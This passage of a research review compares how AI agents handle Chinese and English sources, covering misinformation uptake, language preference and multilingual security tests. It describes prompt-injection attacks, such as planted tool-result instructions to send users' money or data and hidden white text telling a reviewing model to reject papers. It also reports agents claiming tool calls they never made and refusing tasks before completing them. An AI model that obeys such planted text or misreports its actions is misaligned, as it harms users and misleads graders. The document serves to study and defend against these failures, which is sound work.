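The habit of copying words probably carries over to tool results. A model that copies 纽约 from a user's message could just as well copy 宁波 from a product page into the manager's English-language database, though it might do so less often because the request is in English. Checking this would require a version of Luo and colleagues' test in which the request is in English and the necessary value appears only in a Chinese tool result. *BabelArena* may contain some such cases by accident. Its tasks were originally Chinese, and its instructions for labeling errors have a separate rule for Chinese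 text left untranslated in tool results. Government testers have also seen tool calls with parameters in mixed languages, though in security tests.

A Chinese website can also cause the opposite error. Its search box works best with Chinese words, so an agent that types "steel water bottle" may find little, even if the factory has thousands in stock. The instruction to pass all values in English would make this error more likely, as would a rule to keep the user's language. The agent has to search the site in Chinese and then look up the factory in the manager's database in English. On a large site, poor searches could cause the agent to fail. Huang and colleagues examined 100 failed runs and found that in 40% of them the agent had relied too much on search boxes, often with poorly worded queries.

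Some difficulties in the translated tests should matter less to the manager, whose instruction stays in English. Chinese has no articles and usually doesn't mark plurals, so an instruction that clearly refers to one email in English can become ambiguous in translation. Linguists who reviewed runs for Caciolai and colleagues found that in such cases agents sometimes did more than the user had asked.

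Local conventions, however, may be harder for the manager's agent than for the agents in *WORLDBENCH*, which only had to follow the conventions of the files they were given. The manager's agent has to convert from Chinese conventions to English ones. It must read 1万件 on the factory's page and write "10,000 bottles" in its English report. If it copied the 1 but left out 万 ("ten thousand"), the minimum order would look like a single bottle.

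## False claims and conflicting sources in Chinese and English

The factory's false claim about a food-contact test can mislead the office manager only if the agent finds the Chinese page and then believes it. Whether the agent finds the page (exposure) depends mostly on the search engine and on the language of the agent's searches. Whether it believes the page (uptake) depends on the model and on what else the model has read. The risk is the product of the two:

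P(false answer) = P(page retrieved) × P(claim believed, once retrieved)

If an agent retrieves the page in 20% of runs and accepts its false claim in half of those, it will mislead the manager in 10% of runs. This manager can't count on low exposure, because an agent looking for Chinese suppliers is bound to read Chinese pages. The page can mislead the manager even if it contains no planted instruction.

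### What chatbots repeat in each language

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports an audit of 11 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. NewsGuard asked each tool about ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question and with a leading question that assumed the claim was true. The tools repeated the false claim in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. These figures exclude a third type of prompt, in which the user deliberately tries to produce misinformation.

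One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. When NewsGuard asked about it in English, the chatbot of the French company Mistral said there was no credible evidence of the petition, but in Mandarin it confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Lin and Blachez attribute the overall gap between the two languages to differences in the available sources. For example, Chinese-language sites of the Russian state outlet Sputnik appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones.

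Changing the question's language probably changed most of the sources too, so the audit roughly compares English questions on English content with Mandarin questions on Chinese content and doesn't test language mismatch. It also doesn't separate how much propaganda a chatbot found from how readily it repeated what it found. A chatbot that treated every source equally would still do worse in Mandarin if its Mandarin searches returned more propaganda.

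Training data could also explain some of the difference. Lin and Blachez mention a *Nature* study of a widely used training dataset. Almost a quarter of the dataset's content about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with state-coordinated wording. A model trained on such text could repeat it without retrieving anything. In the audit, stock propaganda phrases appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

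The nine-point gap is fairly uncertain. The tools gave about 20 more false answers in Mandarin than in English, out of 220 in each language. Each claim accounts for 22 answers per language, so one or two claims could produce most of the gap. The results for individual tools are even less certain. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

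When asked in English, the tools repeated 15% of the false claims about the West but 33% of those about Taiwan. In Mandarin, they repeated 25% and 38%, respectively. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little of Taiwan's local news, leaving Chinese state media to fill the gap. Asking in English therefore seems to help less when English-language reporting is scarce.

The false English answers may have come from English pages, since propaganda outlets also publish in English. In a Mandarin answer, Microsoft's Copilot cited an article from AmigoNews.net, an English-language site, to support the petition claim. According to the French government agency Viginum, employees of Chinese state media run that site and 12 other fake news sites. Here the false claim went from an English source into a Chinese answer, the reverse of the manager's case.

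### One false article among thousands

Experimenters can measure the uptake of false claims by ensuring that an agent encounters a false source. *The Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, March 2026) describes four small artificial webs of invented articles. An agent had to answer questions by searching these webs and reading articles, with almost no limit on searching. It could not rely on memory because the events were invented and the researchers dropped any question that a strong model could answer without tools.

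In the attack condition, the agent's first search returned a false article as the top result. The article fitted the question and contained specific, plausible details, such as made-up statistics. All the true articles were still there.

| Agent | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

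With the false article, GPT-5 gave almost three-quarters fewer correct answers. It searched barely more than usual, averaging 6.6 tool calls with the article and 6.5 without it, and its confidence in its wrong answers stayed high. People who tried a sample of the questions scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the true answers were not especially hard to find.

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored close to zero in both conditions. They almost never used the search tool, so their results are weak evidence of how they treat false sources. The other four models are now old, and newer ones may check more carefully.

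Shah and Ozgur didn't vary the language, and their test appears to be entirely in English, so it gives a baseline for how badly one false source can mislead an agent when there is no language barrier. To test the manager's case, one could translate only the false article into Chinese and keep it at the top of the results. If GPT-5's accuracy then fell by much less than 47 points, the change of language would be protecting it somewhat. An English search would rarely put a Chinese page first, but the manager's agent may have to search in Chinese to find the factory.

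### When the Chinese and English pages disagree

Ki, Zhang and colleagues come closer to this test in *Where's Waldo?* (October 2026). They gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked a question about them. The eight models ranged from small open ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5.5. Of the nearly 12,000 questions, 3,787 come from Chinese Wikipedia.

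Each question concerns a fact that someone had added to the non-English article but that was missing from the English one. In the study's "knowledge gap" setting, the models read both articles unchanged. In its "knowledge conflict" setting, a language model first added a different version of the fact to the English article. For example, the Chinese article on Ruud van Nistelrooy says he became Manchester United's interim manager in October 2024, while the altered English article says September.

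The models answered each question once in English and once in the other language, given the same two articles each time. Ki and colleagues used only facts newer than a model's training data and removed questions that the model could answer without the articles. Any difference between the two answers should therefore come from the language of the question. The table shows how often each model gave the true answer when the other article was in Chinese.

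| Model | English article lacks the fact: Chinese question | English question | English article is false: Chinese question | English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 87.5% | 23.9% |
| Grok-4.3 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 83.0% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.4% | 97.3% | 91.8% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 92.7% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 18.2% |
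| Llama-3.1 8B | 96.4% | 67.3% | 85.5% | 7.3% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 69.1% | 45.5% | 63.6% | 7.2% |

When the English article lacked the fact, the question's language made little difference to the stronger models. GPT-5.5 found the answer in the Chinese article equally often for English and Chinese questions. The three small models did worse with English questions, but their percentages are all consistent with counts out of 55, so they may be based on few questions.

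When the two articles conflicted, GPT-5.5 gave the true answer to 87.5% of the Chinese questions but only 23.9% of the English ones, although it had read the same two articles each time. Models tend to give the answer found in the article written in the question's language. This is a form of language preference, a model's tendency to favor sources in one language when equally good sources are available in several.

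The manager faces the reverse of the case in the table, where the Chinese article was true and the English one false. Ki and colleagues also tested false foreign articles against true English ones, but they report those results only for all five languages together. A separate control, in which both articles gave the true fact, shows how well the models did without a conflict.

| English questions, all five languages | Both articles true | Foreign article false | Loss in points |
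|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 67.7% | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 72.6% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 76.5% | 22.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 77.9% | 22.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 99.6% | 80.9% | 18.7 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 84.0% | 69.4% | 14.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 95.9% | 81.6% | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.4% | 86.3% | 12.1 |

A false article in a foreign language can change the answer to an English question, even when a true English article appears beside it. In this case, GPT-5.5's accuracy on English questions fell by about 23 points. When the false article was in English and the true one in Chinese, accuracy fell roughly three times as much, from about 99% to 24%.

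The three small models lost the least, 12 to 15 points, while the five larger ones lost 19 to 32. In the first table, the small models also had the most trouble using Chinese articles. This fits the suspicion that some models are less misled by foreign text partly because they understand it poorly.

These losses only estimate how often the false article misled the models, since some wrong answers may have had other causes. The figure for Chinese alone could also differ from the five-language average.

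The preference persisted in a more realistic setting with six documents. For a sample of 100 questions, Ki and colleagues added four pages from a web search, two in each language. With a false English article among the documents, GPT-5.5 gave the true answer to 84.9% of the questions asked in the foreign language and 16.8% of those asked in English. The researchers found little evidence that article length, article order or the local nature of the topic explained the preference.

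### Giving the model a way to report a conflict

The Waldo prompt calls for a one-sentence answer and a citation of the most relevant document. That leaves little room to say that the sources disagree, though that would often be the best answer. An agent that told the manager "the factory's page lists 10,000 bottles, but an English directory lists 1,000" would have helped, whichever figure was right.

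A smaller study did ask for conflicts. In June 2026, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, introduced X-RAMDocs-ZHEN, a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a system has fetched and placed in its input. The test has 300 items, 50 in each of six conditions:

- only a Chinese text, which is correct
- only an English text, which is correct
- a Chinese and an English text that agree
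- a true Chinese text and a false English one
- a true English text and a false Chinese one
- a conflict between the languages, in most cases with irrelevant text added

Kang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest setup, it received all the texts at once and returned an answer and a flag for any conflict. It answered 87% of the items correctly and flagged 74% of the conflicts. Even a small model can often detect that a Chinese and an English source disagree if the prompt gives it a place to record the disagreement.

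The fifth condition, with an English question, is the manager's case. The paper omits the breakdown by which language was false, for reasons of space, so its scores can't show whether false Chinese texts mislead the model more or less than false English ones. The breakdown might not settle much, because only 125 of the 300 questions are in English, and an even spread would put about 21 of them in the fifth condition.

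The texts are also unusually easy to read because many contain a fixed phrase such as "the answer is". A simple rule that looks for these phrases scores 100% without a language model. When Kang and colleagues reworded 100 of the items to remove the phrases, the rule scored zero and the model's accuracy fell to 65%, though the model still flagged 62% of the conflicts.

In a more elaborate method, the model extracts an answer from each text separately and a program compares the answers. This raised accuracy to 96.7% on the original items, but accuracy was only 30% on the reworded ones. The comparison works only if the model extracts the answers correctly, which it often failed to do when the wording was more natural.

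### Using a source without citing it or answering in English

Some studies measure which sources a model cites, as a sign of which ones it prefers. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026; first posted in September 2025) tested six open models on English questions from an online forum, such as how fingerprint unlocking works on phones. The Waldo study's first author had worked on this earlier paper with another group.

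OpenAI's model o3 wrote short reports from English documents and gave a source for each statement. After two automatic checks of the citations, Ki and colleagues kept 792 statements. They showed each statement to the six models and recorded which document number each model would cite. They varied only the language of the correct document, which was either English or one of eight others.

All six models were less likely to cite the correct document when it was in Chinese. Their citation accuracy dropped by 7.5 to 13.7 percentage points, with Llama-3.3 70B falling from 85.9% to 74.1%. Larger models cited more accurately overall but still did better when the document was in English.

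A missing citation doesn't show that a model disbelieved the Chinese document. The design may also favor English because the statements were in English and came from English originals, so a model could sometimes find the right document just by matching words.

Some of the preference is for the language of the question rather than for English. Ki and colleagues repeated the test with questions, statements and documents in the other eight languages. In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. Being the only document in its language may have helped, because accuracy was generally lower when every document was in the question's language.

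Scores based on answers can also be misleading if they count only answers in the expected language. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) give an example in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave the model Aya-Expanse-8B general knowledge questions in English from a test they call GMMLU-Open. A typical question is which god replaced Enlil as the supreme god of Mesopotamia, and an answer is correct if it contains the word "Marduk". Sometimes the model also received a passage with the answer, in English or another language.

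| Aya-Expanse-8B, English questions | Correct, in English | Correct, in another language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 47.9% | not reported | – |
| English passage | 70.4% | not reported | – |
| Foreign passage | 32.7% | 30.8% | 63.5% |

When given the foreign passage, the model often found the right answer but gave it in the language of the passage, although the prompt asked for English. These answers account for 30.8 of the 37.7 points lost between the English and the foreign passage, leaving 6.9 points for misreading and other errors. They also explain why the model's score in the first column is 15 points lower with the foreign passage than with no passage.

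The foreign passages came from many languages, so the figures aren't specific to Chinese. The two conditions probably didn't use exactly the same questions, because some questions had no English passage with the answer and others had no foreign one. Aya-Expanse is also an extreme case. With foreign passages, only 2.6% of Gemma-2-9B's answers and 2.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's were correct but in the wrong language.

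With these answers counted as correct, the four models Qi and colleagues tested lost 5.5 to 11 points on foreign-language passages. They lost 1.5 to 4 points when they only had to choose the letter of the right answer. The models mostly understood the foreign text, and much of their difficulty was in writing the answer in English.

The same scoring problem could hide a successful deception. If an agent repeated the factory's false claim in Chinese, a test that searched its answer for the English claim would count the agent as having resisted. The Waldo scores are less prone to this error because the grading model is instructed to ignore the language of the answer.

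### Whether preferring English protects English speakers

If models favor sources in the language of the question, English speakers have some protection from false Chinese pages when a true English page is available, since GPT-5.5 lost far less accuracy to a false foreign-language article than to a false English one. But the preference depends on a source's language, not its accuracy, so it can just as easily lead a model to favor a false English page over a true Chinese one.

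Suppose a Chinese page and an English page disagree, and the English page is right with probability q. On the Waldo figures, GPT-5.5 gives an English speaker the true answer with a probability of about

0.765q + 0.239(1 − q)

The first number is an average over five languages and the second is for Chinese, so these estimates are rough. If the English page is right 90% of the time, the model is right about 71% of the time. If each page is equally likely to be right, the model is right about half the time. If the English page is right 20% of the time, the model is right about 34% of the time.

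The office manager could easily be in that last position. A factory's own figure for its minimum order is usually more reliable than an English trade directory's. If the directory still lists an old minimum of 1,000 bottles, an agent that prefers English may dismiss the correct Chinese figure of 10,000.

An agent may even choose an English page that doesn't answer the question over a true Chinese page. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki and colleagues gave models one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage on a similar topic. The models cited the relevant passage less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English than when both were in English. They cited it more often when the languages were reversed.

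Foreign text can still influence a model's answers. Qi and colleagues gave models a passage with the answer, in a different language from the question, and then added three related passages that didn't contain it. The added passages were only a little less distracting in other languages than in the question's language. Averaged over 24 question languages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 49.6% when they were in the question's language, and to 53.8% when they were in other languages.

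The preference gives no protection when the only source is Chinese. When the English article lacked the fact, GPT-5.5 accepted the Chinese article's version 99.3% of the time. That version was true, but the model had no independent way to know this, because the fact was newer than its training data. It would probably have accepted a plausible false claim just as often. The factory's claim about its food-contact test is likely to appear only in Chinese, since few English pages will cover one Ningbo factory's bottles.

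Someone who wants to mislead English speakers can therefore pick a subject that English sources don't cover, or publish the false claim in English and benefit from the preference for English sources. NewsGuard's results on Taiwan are consistent with the first approach, though they don't show which language the false sources were in.

Training can remove much of a model's preference for articles in the question's language, but that doesn't teach it to identify the correct source. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki and colleagues trained three small models on cases where the models had followed the article in the question's language. Llama-3.1 8B's rate of correct answers to English questions rose from 15.7% to 87.0%, almost as high as for questions in the other languages. But the correct answer was always in the foreign-language article, so the model could have reached this score by learning to follow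 that article every time.

The gap between the languages also closed when the English article was the true one. However, Ki and colleagues describe rerunning the experiments for that case, so the models may just have learned the opposite habit. A better test would mix both kinds of conflict in training, so the model couldn't succeed by always trusting the same language. A model that had only learned to trust foreign pages would be more likely to believe the factory's false claim, even if an English page contradicted it.

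## Security tests of agents in English and Chinese

An agent that relies on the factory's false certificate gives the office manager a bad answer, but one that follows the factory's grey line might also place an order or send the manager's data to a stranger. A group of governments has tested agents for this kind of failure in both English and Chinese.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report on tests by AI safety institutes and other government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, and by the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Australia analysed the Mandarin results. The full report came out in January 2026, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on the exercise, *Advancing methods for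 agentic evaluations across domains*, in July 2025, so the models are probably well over a year old. The department says the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, and Seah and colleagues don't name the models they tested.

### How the governments ran the tests

The institutes tested two agents. Model A is large and has closed weights, so only its developer can run it. Model B is smaller and open, and its developer lists English, French and Hindi among its supported languages, but not Chinese. Each agent attempted 156 tasks once in each language, using tools that only simulated their effects.

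In 38 of the tasks, the user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the tool's result contains a planted instruction to send the user's money or private data to a third party. These tasks come from two public English benchmarks, with 13 fraud tasks from AgentDojo and 25 data-leak tasks from InjecAgent. In another 93 tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In the remaining 25, the user asks for something harmless that an agent could easily do unsafely, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contains a password.

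The teams translated the tasks partly by machine and partly by hand, and native speakers checked the results. They also translated the tools, which was harder because a name in a task has to match the name in the tool, or the agent will look for something that doesn't exist. They translated tool and variable names only where this fitted normal coding practice in the language. They also machine-translated the system prompt, the instructions an agent receives before the user's request.

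In a Chinese run, the task and most of the content were therefore in Chinese. The planted instructions were presumably in Chinese too, since they were part of the tool results, but the Mandarin team doesn't describe its choices. In the earlier notation, the exercise compares A(E,E,E) with A(Z,Z,Z).

Human annotators read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and marked it as a pass, a fail or "not applicable". They used "not applicable" when they couldn't judge the agent's safety, for example because of a technical breakdown. Two further models, C and D, graded the same records. The annotators' main worksheet left out the models' verdicts so that they wouldn't influence the annotators' grading.

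### What the percentages measure

The human grades for the tasks with planted instructions were as follows.

| Pass rate | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, fraud (13 tasks) | 31% | 8% |
| Model A, leakage (25 tasks) | 84% | 56% |
| Model B, fraud (13 tasks) | 23% | 8% |
| Model B, leakage (25 tasks) | 4% | 20% |

The Mandarin team writes that both models are more vulnerable in Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with Model B's leakage figures. The Japanese team's table lists the same English leakage figures, 84% and 4%, as pass rates, so a higher percentage is safer. Model A did worse in Chinese on both kinds of task, while Model B did worse on fraud and better on leakage. Over all 38 tasks, Model B passed four in English and six in Chinese, so the Mandarin team's statement is true of both models on fraud, but not of Model B overall.

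The attack success rate can't be calculated from the pass rate alone, because successful attacks aren't the only outcome that lowers the pass rate. An agent passes if it ignores or refuses the planted instruction. It fails if it carries out any part of that instruction or refuses the user's harmless request. Runs marked "not applicable" also lower the pass rate because they stay in the total. Model A's 56% pass rate in Chinese therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the attacks succeeded, and the Mandarin results don't include the breakdown needed to calculate the attack success rate.

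The numbers are also small. Model A's passes on leakage fell from 21 to 14. If language made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time. A gap at least as large as Model B's rise from one pass to five would occur about 19% of the time. Even the English grades are uncertain, since the Japanese annotators passed Model B on two of the 13 fraud tasks and the Australian figures imply three passes.

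Broken Chinese tools probably don't fully explain Model A's drop. On the 25 harmless tasks without planted instructions, it passed 72% in English and 68% in Chinese, so it could do ordinary work in Chinese about as well. When the user was malicious, its pass rate fell from 56% in English to 38% in Chinese on fraud, and from 34% to 17% on leakage. This suggests that its Chinese safety training is weak in general, not just against planted instructions.

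Model B's results are harder to interpret. It passed only 12% of the same harmless tasks in English and 48% in Chinese. The Mandarin team attributes the low English figure mainly to tool calls that failed or stopped midway. The apparent improvement on leakage could have a similar cause, so it may not show that Model B resists planted instructions better in Chinese.

### A weak agent can look like a safe one

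Several other teams published results for the same 38 tasks.

| Pass rate with planted instructions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% |
| Kiswahili | 79% | 32% |
| Hindi | 61% | 11% |
| Japanese | 58% | 13% |
| Telugu | 53% | 5% |
| Chinese | 39% | 16% |

Model A passed least often in Chinese, even though models usually have far more training data in Chinese than in Telugu or Kiswahili. The Canadian team's results in Farsi could explain this. The team found planted instructions less effective in Farsi than in English, but the agents' tool calls also failed much more often in Farsi. It suspects that the agents were worse at following the planted text, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Similarly, Model A may have been good enough at Chinese to follow the planted instructions without having learned to resist them.

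Differences in grading could also explain part of the pattern, since a different national team handled each language. Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks in Kiswahili, as graded by the Kenyan team, but four in English. It would be surprising if the model were really that much safer in Kiswahili.

A later test by the Singapore and Korea institutes dealt with this problem more carefully. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) studied leaks during ordinary work, without any attacker, and scored safety separately from task success. If an agent never sent an email, they excluded the check for secrets in that email from the safety score, and they recorded how often such exclusions occurred. Applying the same method to the Chinese runs would show how many passes came from agents that had read the planted instruction and could have carried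 it out.

### What the testers saw in the Chinese runs

Both agents' output was understandable in more than 97% of cases in each language, but the Mandarin team saw more problems with the agents' actions in Chinese. In one task that required Chinese names, the agents planned and answered in Chinese but passed English values to the tools, so they completed only part of the task. This is the wrong-language value error described earlier, except that here the tools expected Chinese.

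In another task, the agents described steps or tool calls that they had never made. Agents also refused a request at first but then completed it. A grader who read only the messages to the user could record harm that never occurred or a refusal that didn't last. The Korean team saw similar contradictions in Korean. Some agents warned against a task and then carried it out, while others started a harmful tool call but refused the task in their final answer.

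The two model judges disagreed with people much more often in Chinese.

| Disagreement with human graders | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, fraud | 12% | 34% |
| Model C, leakage | 20% | 52% |
| Model D, fraud | 16% | 45% |
| Model D, leakage | 34% | 65% |

Model D's developer says the model supports only English, which might explain some of its errors, but Model C also got much worse. The Chinese figures may be inflated. They imply overall disagreement of about 43% for Model C and 55% for Model D, while the main report gives maximums of 36% and 41% across all languages. The main report leaves out runs that people marked "not applicable", but the Mandarin team seems to have counted them, since it cites them as one reason for the high leakage figures.

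Errors by model judges can distort comparisons between languages. Both judges were stricter than people in Chinese but more lenient in most other languages, so relying on them would make agents look less safe in Chinese than people found them. Such errors can also hide differences. On the leakage tasks with planted instructions, Japanese annotators passed Model A 84% of the time in English and 76% in Japanese, while a model judge passed it 28% of the time in both.

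### Chinese tasks in an English environment

*MAPS* tests a different combination by translating only the users' instructions. Hofman and colleagues took its 805 tasks from four English benchmarks, and each task is available in English and eleven other languages. Of the 805 tasks, 400 come from the Agent Security Benchmark, which attacks agents with planted instructions, false entries in their memory and other methods. The agents play roles such as travel agent or system administrator.

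The table shows the results when all the agents used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

| Benchmark | English | Chinese | Average of eleven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: research questions, share correct | 55.3% | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| MATH: mathematics, share correct | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench: software bugs, share solved | 32% | 31% | 32% |
| Agent Security Benchmark, attack success rate | 32.7% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

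Chinese has the worst security result of any of the languages. With 400 tasks, the standard error of the 26-point difference between English and Chinese is about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain it. Translation errors probably can't explain it either, since native speakers judged about 94% of the translations they checked to be answerable. However, the published ratings cover only ten of the languages and omit Chinese.

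The effect depends on the model. With Qwen2-7B, an older Chinese model, attacks succeeded in 44.7% of the Chinese tasks and 48.2% of the English ones. Chinese was the safest of the twelve languages for this model, and Hofman and colleagues attribute this to its training in Chinese. The 3.5-point gap is weak evidence for that explanation. In another set of results, apparently for the same model, the English rate is 53.4%.

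Hofman and colleagues also tried translating the Chinese tasks back into English before the agent saw them. With GPT-5-mini, this lowered the attack success rate to 35.5%, close to the original English rate. Letting the agent decide whether to translate worked almost as well, with a rate of 36.0%. Translation could therefore help protect Chinese users of English systems, though it was less effective on average across the eleven languages, lowering the rate from 47.3% to 40.4%.

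The language of the attacks isn't entirely clear. According to the description of the data, the adversarial prompts were left unchanged in English, but in the discussion, successful attacks are attributed to direct translations of English prompts. If the first account is right, the main comparison is between A(E,E,E) and A(Z,E,E).

Hofman and colleagues report larger losses on benchmarks where more of the prompt was translated. GAIA and security prompts are mostly ordinary language, so translation changes most of the text, and losses on these two benchmarks were large. MATH and SWE-Bench prompts contain many equations or a lot of code, which translation leaves unchanged, and scores on these benchmarks barely changed. One agent showed the same pattern, losing about 12 points on GAIA and about one on MATH.

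This correlation covers only four benchmarks, which differ in much more than the share of translated text. For example, mathematics and programming problems have precise solutions, and a misunderstood word may matter less in them. A stronger test would translate different amounts of the same task. The correlation also concerns the instructions, so the office manager can't use it to predict how an agent will handle a short English request and a long Chinese product page.

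### Weakness in Chinese and mismatch

The joint exercise and *MAPS* measure different things, and neither gives the figure that the manager needs. To see why, suppose that the planted instruction is always in the same language as the content. Let *a* be the change in the attack success rate when the task is in Chinese, *b* the change when the content is in Chinese, and *m* the extra change when the two languages differ. Compared with an all-English run, the differences are:

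| What is in Chinese | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Task and content, as in the joint exercise | a + b |
| Task only, as in *MAPS* | a + m |
| Content only, as for the office manager | b + m |

The mismatch term *m* doesn't appear in the first row because an all-Chinese run has no more mismatch than an all-English one. An agent could be very vulnerable to mismatch and still score the same in both runs. If it does worse in the all-Chinese run, the cause must be a weakness in handling Chinese tasks, Chinese content or both.

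Even together, the two kinds of test can't determine how much the attack success rate would rise for the manager. Suppose that putting everything into Chinese raises the rate by 10 points and putting only the task into Chinese raises it by 8. If *m* is zero, then *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, and the manager faces a rise of 2 points. If *m* is 5, then *a* is 3 and *b* is 7, and the manager faces a rise of 12. Both possibilities fit the test results. Translating the *MAPS* tasks back into English doesn't help either, because it removes both the Chinese task and the mismatch.

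*Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a test of how well agents resist social engineering, is even harder to interpret in these terms because its Chinese scenarios aren't translations of the English ones and reflect a different social setting. Attacks on seven models succeeded 23.3% of the time in 79 Chinese scenarios and 17.4% of the time in 73 English ones. The rate was higher in Chinese in 12 of 14 areas, from shopping to government services, but the Chinese scenarios may just contain more convincing tricks.

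Nawal and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating weakness in a language from a mismatch between languages, because they varied the language of the request and of the fetched page separately. When users made harmful requests that named an English page, ten models fetched it for 46.9% of the English requests and, on average, 53.9% of the Chinese ones. The average across all six non-English languages was 67.4%. After fetching the page, four commercial models gave harmful answers to an average of 46.5% of English requests and 69.2% of Chinese ones.

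When Nawal and colleagues kept the request in English and translated only the page, they found no consistent increase in harmful answers. Translating either the request or the page alone creates a language mismatch, but only translating the request clearly increased harm. The most likely explanation is that these models are worse at refusing requests in Chinese, and that mismatch by itself adds little. A mismatch effect could still be hidden if models make less use of harmful material in Chinese. Testing Chinese requests with Chinese pages would help settle this, but Nawal and colleagues didn't test that combination.

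The effect of the request's language also varies between tests. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, February 2026) found that requests in six non-English languages, including Chinese, did not consistently increase agents' help with illicit tasks. Both studies test harmful requests from users, but an agent that is good at refusing those can still mistake text on a web page for part of its task.

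## Planted instructions in a different language from the task

The joint exercise translated nearly everything, and *MAPS* translated the user's request. In the office manager's case, the request stays in English and the factory decides what goes on its page. Several studies come closer to this case by changing only the language of the planted text or of the document around it. Most put a non-English line into English content, so they measure A(E,E,p) for different planted languages p. One puts an English line into non-English documents. None measures A(E,Z,Z), a Chinese line on a Chinese page, which is what a factory in Ningbo could most easily write.

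### White text in papers under review

In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) had a language model review 484 papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The papers and the instructions to the model were in English. The model gave each paper a score out of ten and one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept.

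The researchers then made four altered copies of each paper, adding a line of white text at the bottom of the first page that instructed the model to reject the paper and give it a low score. The line was in English in one copy and in machine-translated Japanese, Chinese or Arabic in the others. The researchers asked for a low score, rather than the high one a cheating author would want, because accepted papers' scores have more room to fall.

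| Language of the hidden line | Average change in score | Harsher decision | Acceptance reversed | Acceptance turned into strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 18.4% | 0% |

The last two columns give shares of all 484 papers, including those the model had not originally accepted. The English line reversed about 254 acceptances and the Chinese line about 251, so Chinese worked nearly as well for an attacker who only wanted to keep a paper out. However, the Chinese line led to milder verdicts. About 107 of its 251 reversals were strong rejections, while all of the English line's were.

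The Arabic instruction seems to have failed, but the decision changed for 37% of papers. Nearly as many of these changes were for the better as for the worse, and the average score barely moved. The model probably wasn't following the instruction, but a little extra text was enough to change some decisions. Some of the reversals in the other languages may have the same cause. A harmless line of white text in each language would have shown how many, but the study has no such control. The four-point drop in the average score with Chinese text is much too large for extra text alone to explain.

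Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows Arabic instructions less reliably because developers train models mostly on English. The Arabic may also have been garbled before it reached the model. The researchers extracted the text from PDF files, which can scramble right-to-left scripts, and they report no check for this. The model saw only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, but this limit can't explain much of the difference, since the English instruction in the same place changed 99.6% of the decisions.

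The reviewer was a version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024 that ran on a laptop. It had no tools, so it wasn't a full agent, and the worst it could do was give a bad review. But even this small model, working in English, often followed a Chinese instruction in an English document.

### A model that obeyed Russian more than English

Planted text is sometimes more effective in a language other than English. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had two open models judge how relevant passages were to search queries, using a standard English test collection. They planted instructions in eight languages, none of them Chinese. For six of those languages, the table shows how often the models rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had.

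| Language of the planted instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
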